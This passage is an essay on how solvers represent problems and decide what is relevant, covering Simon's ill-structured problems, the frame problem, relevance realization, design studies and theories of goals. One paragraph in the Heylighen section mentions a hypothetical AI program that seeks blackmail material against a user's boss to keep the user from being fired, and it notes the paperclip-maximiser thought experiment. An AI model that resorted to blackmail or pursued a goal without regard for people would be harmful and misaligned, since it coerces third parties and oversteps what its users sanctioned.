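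Chen and colleagues compared the two models on the original maze data, using the best-fitting version of Ho's model, in which people revise their picture of the maze as they go. Both models matched people's memory for the location of obstacles very well, with correlations of 0.95 for the new model and 0.93 for Ho's. The new model did clearly better when people had to uncover obstacles with the mouse, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 in two experiments, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for Ho's.

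A new experiment tested the two models against each other more directly. People saw a ball above a set of obstacles, predicted which of five buckets it would fall into, and then recalled where an obstacle had been. Some obstacles were certain to be in the ball's way but didn't change which bucket it landed in. Others strongly affected where it landed, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. Ho's formula favours the second type and leaves out the first, while the new model predicts better memory for the first. People's memory had a correlation of 0.84 with the new model's predictions and −0.65 with those of Ho's formula.

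This result counts against the claim that people's pictures meet the formula's standard. It doesn't refute the formula as a standard for the ideal picture, which is how Ho and colleagues meant it. It is also understandable that people fall short here, since they can't tell that a collision makes no difference until they have imagined it.

Computer simulations suggest that building a representation step by step usually works well. In 40 randomly generated mazes, Chen and colleagues penalized each method for the length of its route, the amount of searching it did and the number of objects in its representation. Their step-by-step model scored best under most combinations of penalties. Ho's method scored best when there was no penalty for searching and a small one for objects. When the penalty for searching was large and the penalty for objects was small, including every object scored best.

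This defends the search model better than the 1975 lecture did, because an ordinary search for a path produces the simplified picture along the way, without needing a second space. Simon had described something similar in design, where doing the work brings new considerations to mind from memory.

Both models, though, start with much of the framing already done. In Ho's model, every picture has the same states, moves and rewards as the full task and differs only in which obstacles it includes. In the model of Chen and colleagues, somebody has already picked out the moving object and the goal, and decided that an object matters if it is in the way. They acknowledge that their scenes are static and contain only a handful of relevant objects, and that people can miss a relevant moving object unless somebody points it out. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025)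 applies Ho's formula to driving, where someone who pictures only the car she is overtaking may hit another in the passing lane. This, too, is a choice about which objects to include. Such a choice could not produce the proof about the checkerboard, which replaces the positions of the tiles with two numbers that were not mentioned in the problem.

### The regress

The suggestion that people search for representations therefore faces an objection, which can be set out in steps:

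1. A solver can't start a search without a problem space and a test.
2. If the solver chooses a representation by search, it needs a space of possible representations and a test for good ones.
3. There are many possible spaces of representations and many possible tests, so the solver's choice of representation already depends on one particular way of framing that choice.
4. If the solver found that framing by search as well, it needed a further space and a further test.
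5. A solver with limited time can carry out only a limited number of searches.
6. Therefore every solver at some point relies on a space and a test that it did not find by search.

The argument is valid, but people may still search for representations, and may do so often. It shows only that search cannot explain where *all* representations come from. In Ho's model, for example, the researchers supplied both the search space (sets of obstacles) and the test (the value of the resulting plan).

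Defenders of the search model can accept the conclusion but deny that it undermines the model. A solver might have a few built-in ways of changing any representation, such as ignoring a feature, treating similar states as one, or combining several moves into one. Amarel used all three to simplify the river-crossing problem. If the list of such changes were fixed, the regress would stop after one step.

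The test is harder to build in, because outside puzzles nobody has the complete rules. Amarel had the complete rules of the missionaries puzzle, so he could prove that it made no difference which missionary was which and safely ignore the distinction.

### The frame problem

The difficulty of knowing what one can ignore first came up as a technical problem in logic. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, when they were trying to express the effects of actions in logical formulas from which a program could draw conclusions. If you write that painting a box changes its colour, it doesn't follow logically that the box stays where it was or still contains the same things, so you have to write that down too. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, there may be up to 100,000 such statements, almost all of them that an action leaves a property unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes called this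 the frame problem.

Planning programs assume that an action changes only what its description mentions. On the route map, driving from S to A changes only which town the driver is in. Logicians later found rigorous ways to express this assumption, and Raymond Reiter published an influential one in 1991. The technical problem is therefore largely solved, at least where somebody can list the effects of each action.

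In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the name "frame problem" for the broader problem of deciding what is relevant, which he illustrated with three imaginary robots. Each robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room that contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the first robot pulls the wagon out. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but hasn't worked out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it acts. It is still proving trivial consequences, such as that the walls will keep their colour, when the bomb goes off. The third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and is still listing the irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off.

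The third robot fails because it has to examine each item to discover that it can ignore it, which saves no work. A walker that compares pictures of the room exactly gains nothing for the same reason. The method of Chen and colleagues would work here because the bomb is on the wagon. A robot that imagined pulling the wagon and looked at what was on it would see the bomb without ever thinking about the walls. But if a thin wire ran from the wagon to a detonator behind a cupboard, the robot would have to know to look there. Chen and colleagues chose tasks in which objects affect each other only when they are close together and everything stays in view. Most of what is relevant to a marriage or a business plan isn't nearby in this sense.

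### Relevance realization

*Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards, 2012) treats deciding what is relevant as a problem for the whole study of the mind. It calls the process by which a mind picks out what matters from everything it could consider "relevance realization". According to a listener's notes on *Ep. 29* of Vervaeke's recorded lectures, he applies the idea widely. Two things are similar only in respect of the features that count, and people in conversation always mean more than they put into words. Short-term memory has to keep out what doesn't matter, and a robot has to find the important side effects of its actions among endless trivial ones.

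Heylighen (2026) reports in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that Vervaeke and colleagues use chess to show why a mind can't consider everything. In their example, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn and a game has about 60 turns, so there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

The figure shows that nobody could examine every sequence one at a time, but it shows less about how hard a problem is. Suppose a driver has to pass through 60 towns in a fixed order, with 30 roads from each town to the next. There are again 30⁶⁰ routes, but she can find the shortest one by picking the shortest road on each leg, which means looking at only 60 × 30 = 1,800 roads. Chess can't be split up this way, because an early move changes what is possible later on, but chess programs and masters manage by using heuristics. Chess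 is also a poor example of the frame problem, since the rules already settle what the pieces are, how they may move and what counts as winning. The figure measures the size of a search within a given problem space, whereas Dennett's robots had difficulty deciding what to think about.

Vervaeke thinks science can study how minds come to treat things as relevant, but he doesn't expect to find a rule for relevance. According to notes on *Ep. 30*, he argues that a science needs categories whose members have enough in common to support generalisations, and that relevant things have too little in common. The price of petrol matters to a driver but not to a chess player, and it may stop mattering to the driver tomorrow. Similarly, fit animals have no single feature that makes them all fit, but natural selection explains how they come to fit their surroundings.

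His own explanation centres on a trade-off between efficiency and resilience, which notes on *Ep. 31* illustrate with machines. A general-purpose machine is efficient because its owner uses it all the time. A special-purpose machine sits idle for long periods but works better in some situations. A mind likewise has to keep adjusting how much it relies on a few methods it can use almost everywhere and how much it keeps others in reserve. *Rationality and relevance realization* argues that nobody can work out the best balance in advance, and that an organism has to keep adjusting it in unfamiliar situations.

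The trade-off need not conflict with Ho's formula, which defines a best picture for every task, because the formula assumes that the task is known and the trade-off concerns what to do when it isn't. But the trade-off is still a very general explanation. Ho and Chen and their colleagues predicted which obstacles people would remember, and one model was wrong about some of them. For the trade-off to explain behavior as precisely, researchers would have to specify when the balance shifts and what a particular person will notice or overlook as a result.

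### Whether relevance can be computed

Jaeger, Riedl, Vervaeke and colleagues (2024) claim in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational. This claim is much stronger than the chess argument can support. Heylighen calls the 30⁶⁰ sequences "absolutely uncomputable", meaning that no physical computer could get through them all. The task is still computable in the mathematical sense, because a program that tried the sequences one by one would eventually finish.

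Some questions are uncomputable in the stricter sense. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. His proof depends on an exact definition of the question. Nobody has defined relevance that exactly, and if Vervaeke is right, nobody could, which would make it hard to prove that no program can compute relevance.

Programs learn to read handwriting from examples, although no one has managed to write down what all handwritten versions of a letter have in common. This is evidence against a reply that a supporter might make, that nobody can program what nobody can define. The lack of a definition shows that programmers can't write the rules by hand, but a program may still be able to acquire them.

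Every computation works on a description whose contents must be decided before it begins, but an earlier computation can prepare that description. For example, a program that turns a camera image into a list of objects prepares the description for a second program that plans a robot's movements. So the order of events doesn't show, as is sometimes argued, that deciding what is relevant can't itself be a computation. The first program also has a starting point it didn't choose, namely the image and whatever it has learned about images. This is the conclusion of the regress argument again, and it applies to people as much as to computers.

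A more serious argument starts from open-ended evolution, which Jaeger and colleagues connect with relevance realization. Living things keep producing new possibilities, and no list made beforehand could contain them all. For example, nobody could list every use of a screwdriver, because someone may always find another. A program that can only choose from a list fixed by its designer will therefore miss some possibilities. But a program can also generate possibilities from rules, just as a few rules of grammar generate infinitely many sentences, including ones nobody has ever thought of. The rules don't pick out which sentences are worth saying, however. So the argument shows how much a theory of relevance has to explain, but not that the explanation can't be computational.

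### Whether intelligence needs particular values

Heylighen thinks programs can deal with relevance but need values to do it. He argues against the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent with any level of intelligence could in principle pursue any goal. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the whole universe into paperclips.

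According to Heylighen, a machine that judged everything by the number of paperclips would never get started, because an agent has to ignore almost everything in order to act. In animals, values largely determine what is ignored, because the eyes go to dangers and opportunities and pass over whatever makes no difference to survival. The machine would have to list everything that might hinder production, including hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, then list the ways of preventing each one and check how they affect one another. For example, if it replaced wood with metal to keep out termites, it would have more trouble with rust. Heylighen calls this the frame problem, though it is closer to the explosion of possible move sequences in chess.

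The argument gives good reason to think that an intelligent agent needs some way to filter what it considers, but weaker reason to think that the filter must come from values other than the agent's goal. The estimates in A* are such a filter. The driver uses them to decide which towns to look at first, and she can calculate the airline distance to any destination, whether it is a hospital or a casino. The model of Chen and colleagues finds the obstacles on the way to any square in the maze. In both cases, the goal and some general knowledge are enough to produce the filter. A paperclip machine could likewise treat wire as relevant and birdsong as irrelevant.

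Heylighen thinks that good heuristics usually depend on the type of problem, and that the only general one is to keep moving in whatever direction looks like an improvement. The agent must therefore judge at every step, given the circumstances, whether things are improving. That is easy in a maze, but in a complicated world a single narrow goal may give little guidance about what to do next. An agent could get that guidance from human experience, and would then probably acquire human values too. He thinks this happens in large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous quantities of human writing. A 500-word answer chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. The program never compares these, because its training leads it straight to a few plausible next words.

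If this is right, knowledge and values go together in these programs because of how they learn. But that doesn't establish that all intelligence needs humane values, or even that these programs reliably have them. Heylighen gives zero probability to such a program suggesting human flesh as a raw material for paperclips. But he also warns that a program might try to save a user from being fired by looking for material to blackmail the boss with, and he wants safeguards against this. A program that comes up with blackmail has identified what is relevant to the user's goal without being held back by the values that were supposed to come with that ability.

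### Where the regress can stop

Heylighen's account of evolution is a more useful answer to the regress. When a bacterium senses that the concentration of food is falling, it changes direction. It responds to whether its surroundings are getting better or worse and ignores nearly everything else. It responds this way because bacteria that responded to the wrong things died out, so it didn't have to choose from a range of alternatives.

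The psychologist Donald Campbell called mechanisms like this vicarious selectors, because they do in advance what natural selection would otherwise do. An animal that spits out a poisonous berry because it tastes bitter avoids being killed by it. Later selectors build on earlier ones. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and an animal that can recognise a thorn bush and imagine the pain can avoid the bush without getting hurt first. None of these mechanisms is perfect. For example, some poisonous fruit tastes sweet.

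Individuals also learn to recognise what matters, as chess masters learn to recognise familiar patterns. Newell and Simon thought that a pattern, especially a rare one, can hold an enormous amount of information if it is closely tied to the structure of the problem. A master who recognises such a pattern doesn't first consider other ways of describing the position.

Recognition that doesn't involve searching can still be computation. *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot whose movements depend on two numbers, called its intention. When the robot acts from habits, which it learned earlier by trial and error, the program draws the numbers at random from a fixed distribution that contains no information about any goal. A trained network then turns them into a movement suited to the situation. When the robot has a goal, the program adjusts the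 numbers until the future it predicts matches the goal, and the same network produces the movement. Only acting toward a goal involves a search, but both ways of acting consist entirely of calculations.

A last defence of the search model is that evolution and learning may be searches too, since both produce variations and keep the successful ones. Every representation would then ultimately come from search. This is reasonable as a description, but natural selection doesn't need a representation of the possible organisms or a test to apply to them. Organisms vary, and some leave more descendants. The regress therefore stops at natural selection, because premise 1 applies only to a solver that has to represent its problem before it can work on it. For the same reason, the defence doesn't show that a *person* finds all her representations by searching for them. At some point she relies on what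 evolution, or her own past, has already made noticeable to her.

The experience she relies on may mislead her when a problem is new. With the matchstick equations, a lifetime of arithmetic drew people's attention to the numbers even when they needed to change a sign. So the ability that ends the regress is also one reason people get stuck. Chen and colleagues suggest that in familiar surroundings people combine the two methods, so that someone crossing her home town starts with a few remembered landmarks and then adds whatever she finds in her way. If her initial representation is wrong in a more basic way, adding to it won't help, and she has to learn from how her attempts fail, as some people did with the mutilated checkerboard.

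## Tasks whose requirements emerge during the work

A solver can lay tiles or count colours to find out whether 31 tiles can cover the mutilated checkerboard, but the question is fixed from the start. An architect who agrees to design a house has no such fixed question. The client mentions a budget and a number of bedrooms, and most of the other requirements emerge only once the drawing has begun. In 1973, Simon wrote about such ill-structured problems, whose goal test, problem space or operators nobody can fully state at the outset. He wanted to show that solving them takes no kind of process beyond those used to solve puzzles.

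### Six conditions that few problems meet

"Ill structured" is a leftover category, like "UFO", which only tells us what something is not. Simon therefore began with well-structured problems. He thought an exact definition was impossible, but he collected six conditions that people had proposed at one time or another:

1. There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could apply it.
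2. At least one problem space can represent the start, the goal and every other state that the solver may reach or consider.
3. It can also represent the moves, including illegal ones that the solver may want to think about.
4. One or more problem spaces can represent anything the solver may learn about the problem.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, the problem space predicts the effects with complete accuracy.
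6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computing and search.

A problem is well structured to the extent that it meets these conditions, and some of them depend on how powerful the solver is.

Proving a theorem in formal logic may not be a well-structured problem, even though a program can check any proposed proof and there is no outside world to upset the result. Someone looking for a proof may write down expressions that break the rules of the notation, or work backwards from a formula that nobody has proved yet. She may settle the matter with a truth table, or borrow the plan of a proof she already knows. These methods use knowledge that the original problem space cannot express. The problem is still well structured if somebody has defined them all in advance, but not if they occur to her along the way. Without such methods, the theorem-proving programs of the time usually failed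 on hard theorems, because they had too much to search.

Chess is also difficult because a player cannot take back a move, and the opponent may reply unexpectedly, so the player has to set up the problem again. Simon concluded that choosing a single move can be a well-structured problem but playing a whole game is an ill-structured one.

Since even theorem proving and chess fall short, Simon thought it hardly an exaggeration to say that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a solver. But the chess example also shows a weakness in his definition. Chess lacks structure only because players cannot compute enough. A computer with unlimited power could work out a reply to everything the opponent might do, so for that computer the whole game would be well structured. Unlimited power would not reveal what house a client wants, because that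 problem lacks a test for a solution. Simon treated limited computing power and a missing test as the same condition, and suggested that perhaps only the size of the relevant store of knowledge separates ill-structured problems from the rest. That is plausible for chess, but it is true for the house only if the missing test is already in the architect's memory, the client's or a reference book.

### Designing a house one piece at a time

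A designer starts without a complete list of possible states. An architect may use field stone, reinforced concrete, camel hides or ice, and may begin with the floor plan, the front or a list of the family's needs. Drawings and models predict the finished building only roughly. Simon mentions that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, presumably unintentionally, and that nobody predicted how New York's air would change the colour of the Seagram Building.

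To explain how architects design houses, Simon drew on Walter Reitman's study of a composer who thought aloud while writing a fugue. At the start, almost the only requirement was that the piece be a fugue. The word "fugue" brought to mind an exposition, a development and a conclusion, the exposition brought to mind its themes, and so on. In the same way, "house" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure. The structure needs support, roofing, outer walls and utilities, and the utilities include plumbing, heating and electricity.

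Simon proposed a system with two parts that take turns:

- **A problem solver** of the same type as GPS works in the immediate problem space, which contains the current goals, constraints and ways of generating alternatives.
- **A noticing-and-evoking mechanism** recognises familiar features in that space, or in the drawings and models, and retrieves related information from long-term memory. It adds this information to the problem space or substitutes it for something there, and it can interrupt the problem solver to do so.

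Heating shows how the parts interact. When the architect turns to it, she remembers that the house should stay at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, a difference of 75 degrees. Simon leaves the heat loss of the walls as an unknown. Suppose they and the roof cover 3,000 square feet and lose 0.1 BTU (a unit of heat) per hour for each square foot and each degree. The furnace must then supply

0.1 × 3,000 × 75 = 22,500 BTU per hour.

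She chooses one that supplies 30,000, which passes the test. For as long as she works on the furnace, she has a well-structured problem.

Later she looks at a model of the house and notices that the living room faces a lake. She replaces 500 square feet of wall with glass, which loses ten times as much heat. The loss is now

0.1 × 2,500 × 75 + 1 × 500 × 75 = 56,250 BTU per hour,

and the furnace is far too small. If the glass reminds her of the heating, she can choose a larger furnace or a smaller window. If it does not, the finished house will fail a requirement that an earlier version met.

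Simon acknowledged this danger. He thought architects reduce it by learning to divide the work into parts that affect one another as little as possible, and by settling some matters for the whole house early. He also noticed that the order of the work influences the result. An architect who designs the front first will produce a different house from one who begins by arranging the rooms, even if neither chose a style.

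Simon argued that collecting all the relevant information before starting would not help the architect much in avoiding this. A solver that can handle only a few items at a time would still have to look up each piece when it was needed, and to an observer this would look like the same series of changing problem spaces.

He found the same pattern in a 1923 account of how the British navy designed a battleship. The naval chiefs first stated roughly what speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. The constructors drew an approximate hull, then called in the engineers to place the machinery and the ordnance department to place the guns. Later they called in specialists in torpedoes, electricity, boats and signals. Some fourteen departments helped settle the final details. Here the long-term memory is spread among the departments, and evoking means consulting them. Each department had a fairly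 well-structured task, but the process as a whole met none of the six conditions.

Simon repeated his and Newell's answer about the second chess problem to critics who held that all the real work lies in giving a problem its structure. But he also granted that much of the effort goes into structuring problems, and only a fraction into solving them afterwards. His answer works well for chess puzzles, where the rules and the aim stay the same from one to the next, but less well for an architect who finishes a house and then has to design a clinic.

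### When people disagree about the test

In the same year, Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that public planning differs in kind from solving equations or chess problems. They called planning problems "wicked", in the sense of tricky or malignant, and gave them ten properties:

1. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation.
2. It has no stopping rule.
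3. Its solutions are good or bad, not true or false.
4. It has no immediate or final test, since the consequences of a solution go on spreading.
5. Every attempt counts, because nobody can undo it and try again.
6. It has no complete list of possible solutions or permitted moves.
7. It is essentially unique, so a solution that worked elsewhere may fail because of one overriding difference.
8. It can be a symptom of another problem.
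9. People can explain it in many ways, and the explanation they choose determines the type of solution.
10. The planner has no right to be wrong, because other people live with the results.

Rittel and Webber's main example of a problem with no definitive formulation is poverty. If poverty results from a lack of skills, the solution is education, and if it results from poor health, the solution is medical care. Each diagnosis implies a treatment, so planners cannot finish describing the problem before they begin to think about solutions. Rittel and Webber applied this to optimisation, where a program needs a set of possible solutions, a list of constraints and a measure of performance. They called providing these "the wicked part of the problem" and thought it probably mattered more than finding the optimum afterwards.

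Much of this is compatible with Simon's system, which also starts without a full list of solutions or requirements. Rittel and Webber's planner stops when time, money or patience runs out, or when the plan seems good enough, which Simon would call satisficing. They also claim more than their examples support. They say that finding the problem is the same as finding the solution, but city officials can know that there are too few mental health clinics without knowing where to put new ones or how to staff them. They also treat every attempt as irreversible, but a council can close a street to cars for a month and then reopen it.

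Rittel and Webber's strongest point is that the people affected by a plan judge it by different tests. Suppose a freeway would save 20,000 drivers five minutes each a day, or about 1,667 hours in total, but would destroy 300 homes. If those are the only effects, the freeway is worth building when a home is worth less than about 5.6 hours of saved driving time a day. A program can do this calculation, but the drivers and the residents will disagree about how many hours a home is worth. Rittel and Webber knew of no theory that could settle such a dispute, and they did not think experts could settle it either, because the experts would be promoting their own idea of what is good.

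This difficulty does not arise in Simon's battleship example. When the departments' requirements conflicted, their representatives met and chose the compromises that would least reduce the ship's value, and the naval board approved the result. They could do this because they broadly agreed on what the ship was for and who would make the final decision. Simon's architect has a client who plays a similar role. The noticing-and-evoking mechanism can bring the residents' objections into the problem space, but it does not include a method for weighing them against the drivers' time.

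Donald Schön, a philosopher who studied how professionals work, made a related criticism in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). He argued that professional training concentrates on problem solving and neglects problem setting, in which people choose what to attend to and the context in which to see it. His best-known case is a conversation between an architecture student and her teacher about a school on a steep site. The student cannot make the building fit the slope. Her teacher tells her to impose a regular layout on the site anyway, which she can break open later. As he sketches it, he notices that the drops between the levels are about the height of a small child and would make good nooks. Nobody had asked for nooks, but they then become one of the design's requirements.

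Simon's architect does much the same thing, noticing something in a model and changing the requirements. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Schön thought the teacher's skill lay in judging whether the unplanned result was good, whereas Simon focused on how the relevant information comes to mind. Schön's close reading of a few conversations shows convincingly that such changes occur, but it cannot show how often they do or whether they improve the design.

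### Plans and the current

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman raised a different objection in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). She had watched people use a photocopier with a built-in help program, which tracked their progress by comparing a few signals from the machine with a plan of the job. The program failed to detect misunderstandings that anyone in the room would have noticed. She concluded that people use plans as a resource to prepare for action and to explain it afterwards, but that plans do not control the action itself, which depends on the circumstances of the moment.

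Suchman's example is a canoeist who studies a set of rapids and plans a route between the rocks. Once in the water, she said, the canoeist effectively abandons the plan and relies on skill. In *Situated Action*, Vera and Simon (1993) found this very hard to believe. They argued that a canoeist who is likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out, and that stunt men often say planning is 99% of their work. But Suchman thought the plan still had a purpose, which was to bring the canoeist into the best position for using those skills. Vera and Simon concede in a footnote that she allows a plan to settle how the action begins.

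Their better reply is that most plans are strategies, which make each action depend on what the person finds at the time, rather than fixed lists of actions. The canoeist avoids the nearest rock first and then returns to the planned route. A good route also reduces the number of emergencies that call for quick reactions. Skilled reactions can also follow stored rules, such as "if the road curves to the left, turn left", even when a driver is not aware of using them. Such a strategy, called a policy in reinforcement learning, remains usable when the river turns out to be higher than expected.

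In 1986, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores objected that Simon's theory of limited rationality takes a well-defined problem space for granted. Vera and Simon called this a misrepresentation and pointed to the 1973 paper, in which the problem space keeps changing. The correction is fair, but it means that a defender of the theory can no longer assume that the goal test stays the same.

The wider dispute was about whether such behaviour requires internal symbols at all. Vera and Simon's case that it does is weaker than it looks, because they use "symbol" for any pattern that stands for something and can affect what a system does next, including nerve impulses and the information in DNA. With a definition this broad, it is hard to imagine any skilled behaviour without symbols. Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, a reply to their article, denied that brain structures are the same kind of thing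 as the symbols people create.

The canoe example is less troubling than the house for the idea of a given goal, because the canoeist still wants to reach the bottom of the rapids unhurt, however often she departs from her route. If she stops halfway because an island looks like a good place to spend the night, she has changed the purpose of the trip, and a strategy for getting through the rapids does not cover that change.

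### What designers and artists do

When Simon wrote, the distinction between puzzles and design was supported mostly by examples. Vinod Goel complained in 1992 that nobody seemed to have studied it empirically. He and Peter Pirolli compared transcripts of an architect, a mechanical engineer and a designer of training materials thinking aloud with transcripts of people doing puzzles such as letter arithmetic. They argued that the two types of task have different rules. Someone who lets two letters stand for the same digit is no longer doing the puzzle, but a designer can negotiate with a client about almost anything except the laws of nature.

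The architect in Goel and Pirolli's study had to design an automated post office for a triangular site. When told to stay inside the triangle, the architect objected that a real client would have received a proposal for the whole space between the buildings. People doing letter arithmetic, by contrast, do not propose a different sum. The comparison shows a real difference, but it rests on only three designers. Because Goel and Pirolli chose tasks from opposite ends of the range, it also cannot show whether there is a boundary between them or, as Simon believed, only a gradual change.

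Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, looked more closely at how designers change their task. They gave nine industrial designers, with five to twenty years of experience, two and a half hours each to design a litter system for a new Dutch train. The designers thought aloud while they worked and could ask for information sheets about materials, passengers or the client's wishes. Five design teachers then scored the results for creativity, ergonomics and other qualities, and gave each design an overall mark.

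None of the designers treated the assignment as fixed. One considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor and asked whether that was allowed. He then remembered that trains already had a waste system, the toilets, and was horrified to learn that they emptied onto the track. He decided to change this too, began to design a container that would suck in and compress the litter, and asked to discuss his new reading of the assignment with the railway. The judges gave his design the highest mark for creativity, 7.6 out of 10. Another designer widened the task from a bin to a whole system, then narrowed it by keeping the existing method of emptying the bins. He later dropped the idea of building the bin into a seat because time was short. His design received the highest overall mark, 7.0.

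Dorst and Cross describe this as co-evolution, a term they took from Mary Lou Maher and colleagues. A designer finds some structure in the problem, uses it to form part of a solution, and then sees the problem differently as a result. The aim is a problem and a solution that fit each other. For example, the sheets mentioned in several places that newspapers were a nuisance, and that they made up 40% of what was in the bins. All nine designers thought of collecting newspapers separately, and then reconsidered the rest of the task around that idea. Each thought the idea was original, but all 21 students who had tried the same assignment in an earlier study had thought so too.

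This fits Simon's mechanism rather well, since the designers noticed something in the information in front of them that changed the problem they were working on. The agreement among thirty people also suggests that such a change may depend a good deal on what the experimenters put on the sheets. Simon expected that people would tend to fit new information into ideas they already had, so recognition would often leave their version of the problem unchanged.

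The study is limited as evidence for co-evolution because Dorst and Cross chose episodes that illustrate the model and did not test it against another. It is also hard to tell the problem from the solution, since "collect the newspapers separately" could belong to either. In *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, Kruger and Cross (2006) sorted every statement in the same nine transcripts into one of eight activities. They classed three designers as driven mainly by the problem, three by solutions, two by what they already knew and one by gathering information.

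Kruger and Cross found no simple connection between these strategies and the quality of the designs. The three problem-driven designers averaged 5.2 overall and 5.1 for creativity, and the three solution-driven designers averaged 4.6 and 5.9. But creativity scores within the solution-driven group ranged from 3.2 to 7.6, so the averages of such small groups mean little. The designer who wanted a hole in the floor made no statements that Kruger and Cross counted as defining the problem, although he is the clearest example of someone who changed it. He changed it while generating solutions and asking for information. A researcher who measures how long people spend explicitly defining a problem may therefore miss when they redefine it.

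Later work has extended the idea but has not settled how good an explanation it is. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that episodes of co-evolution went together with expressions of uncertainty, and that they occurred regularly in a professional team, often at the leader's prompting. Their regular occurrence in a team makes them less likely to be a product of studying lone designers in a laboratory. According to *Designing in complexity*, researchers have paid little attention to how a trial solution changes the way a designer sees the problem.

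*The Creative Vision* (1976) reports a well-known study in which Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tested whether finding a good problem leads to better work. They set out 27 objects on a table for 31 male students at an art school in Chicago. Each student chose some of the objects, arranged them on another table and drew them. The researchers recorded how many objects he handled, how closely he explored them, how unusual his choices were and how much he changed the arrangement or the drawing as he worked. Students who scored high on this measure of problem finding tended to make drawings that judges considered more original, and to have had more success as artists about seven years later.

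Because of the follow-up, the result covers more than one afternoon's drawing. But the sample was small and all male, and many of the students had left art by the time of the follow-up. Students who care more about the drawing, or enjoy such exercises, may also handle more objects and draw better without the one causing the other. To show that exploring the objects causes originality, the researchers would have had to assign some students at random to explore more than others. Still, the study suggests that people who leave the question open for longer aren't simply wasting time they could have spent drawing.

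*The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2015) re-examines, after more than forty years of research, Simon's claim that the same principles apply to both kinds of problem. Reed compared how people construct a representation, recall a familiar type of problem and search when they work on puzzles, insight puzzles, classroom problems and design problems. He agreed with Simon, but added that the principles apply differently as problems become less structured. This is a reasonable reading of the studies of designers, who search, recognise and remember as puzzle solvers do. But designers also revise the test a solution must pass, and using the same mental processes as a puzzle solver does not make that revision a search toward a specified goal.

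### Whether a search can have a moving goal

During the few minutes spent on the furnace, the architect is searching for a way to meet a goal. The doubt is whether the model also fits the design as a whole. One way to defend the model is to put the requirements into the state, much as a reward can depend on the past if the state includes a record of it. A state is then a pair (x, R), where x is the design so far and R is the set of requirements the architect currently accepts. Some operators change the house, and others add a requirement to R or remove one. The goal test is whether x meets every requirement in R. This test never changes, although its result depends on R.

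If an architect can change the requirements as she works, she can make a failing design pass by dropping the requirements it doesn't meet. When a glass wall loses more heat than the furnace can supply, she can buy a larger furnace, but she can also stop requiring the house to stay warm. If she drops every requirement, any design counts as a solution.

Forbidding her to remove any requirement would be too strict, because good designers do remove them. The designer on the train gave up the new method of emptying the bins, and the navy dropped requirements when its departments wanted more than one ship could hold. The model therefore needs a rule that distinguishes dropping a requirement for a good reason from dropping it because it is inconvenient. The navy could appeal to the value of the ship, but Simon's system has no general rule, since it explains how requirements enter the problem space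 and not which ones should stay.

As his defenders might say, the goal of producing a house that the client is happy with may stay fixed throughout. That would give the architect a final test but not much help along the way, because she and the client may not know what will satisfy the client until they have seen some designs. The designs may also change what the client wants. A client who asked for a large kitchen may care more about the lake after seeing the model with the glass wall, and it is then unclear whether the architect has discovered what the client wanted all along or helped create a new wish.

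Satisficing fits these tasks better than optimising does. The architect can stop when the house meets the requirements she and the client accept by then. To call it the best house, she would need a path value that also covers the houses she did not design. If she begins with the front, she may end up with requirements about symmetry, and if she begins with the rooms, with requirements about morning light. Each house may meet its own requirements and fail the other's. To rank the two, someone has to decide how much symmetry and morning light are worth, and the client may form an opinion about that only by looking at both designs.

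## Where goals come from

A client who can rank two houses only after seeing both designs does not start with the preferences needed to search for the best house. Some philosophers think she is reasoning about her goals when she forms these preferences. Others think she is finding out what her goals are, and that reasoning can only help her achieve them.

### The instrumental view

According to the instrumental view, people can reason about how to reach their ends but not about which final ends to have. A final end is something a person wants for its own sake. David Hume gave the view its most famous statement in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he called reason the slave of the passions. He thought a passion could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief, such as a fear of something that doesn't exist, or if the person chose means that wouldn't work. Without such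 a mistake, he thought, even preferring the destruction of the whole world to scratching one's finger was not contrary to reason.

Simon agreed with Hume. In *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), he wrote that reason can at best help us work out how to reach a goal, not which goal to pursue, and he compared it to a gun for hire. In the search model, likewise, somebody supplies the goal test and the path value, and the search finds the route.

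In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) defends the view with the case of a man who has a toothache. The man knows that only aspirin will cure it and that taking one would not interfere with anything else he wants. If he still sees no reason to take one, his reasoning has gone badly wrong. But if an aspirin would satisfy none of his past, present or future desires, it is hard to say why he should take it. Fehige adds that it would be presumptuous for a theory of rationality to count collecting stamps as rational and collecting coins as irrational.

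For Fehige, a person desires something if the thought of it would please her when she has it fully and vividly in mind and no drug, bad mood or other disturbance interferes. Not every urge meets this standard. He also thinks people can have reason to change their desires. A smoker, for example, has good reason to lose her taste for cigarettes if she would then satisfy more of her desires overall. On the instrumental view, people can therefore revise their ends, but only to get more of what they want.

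### An entertaining evening

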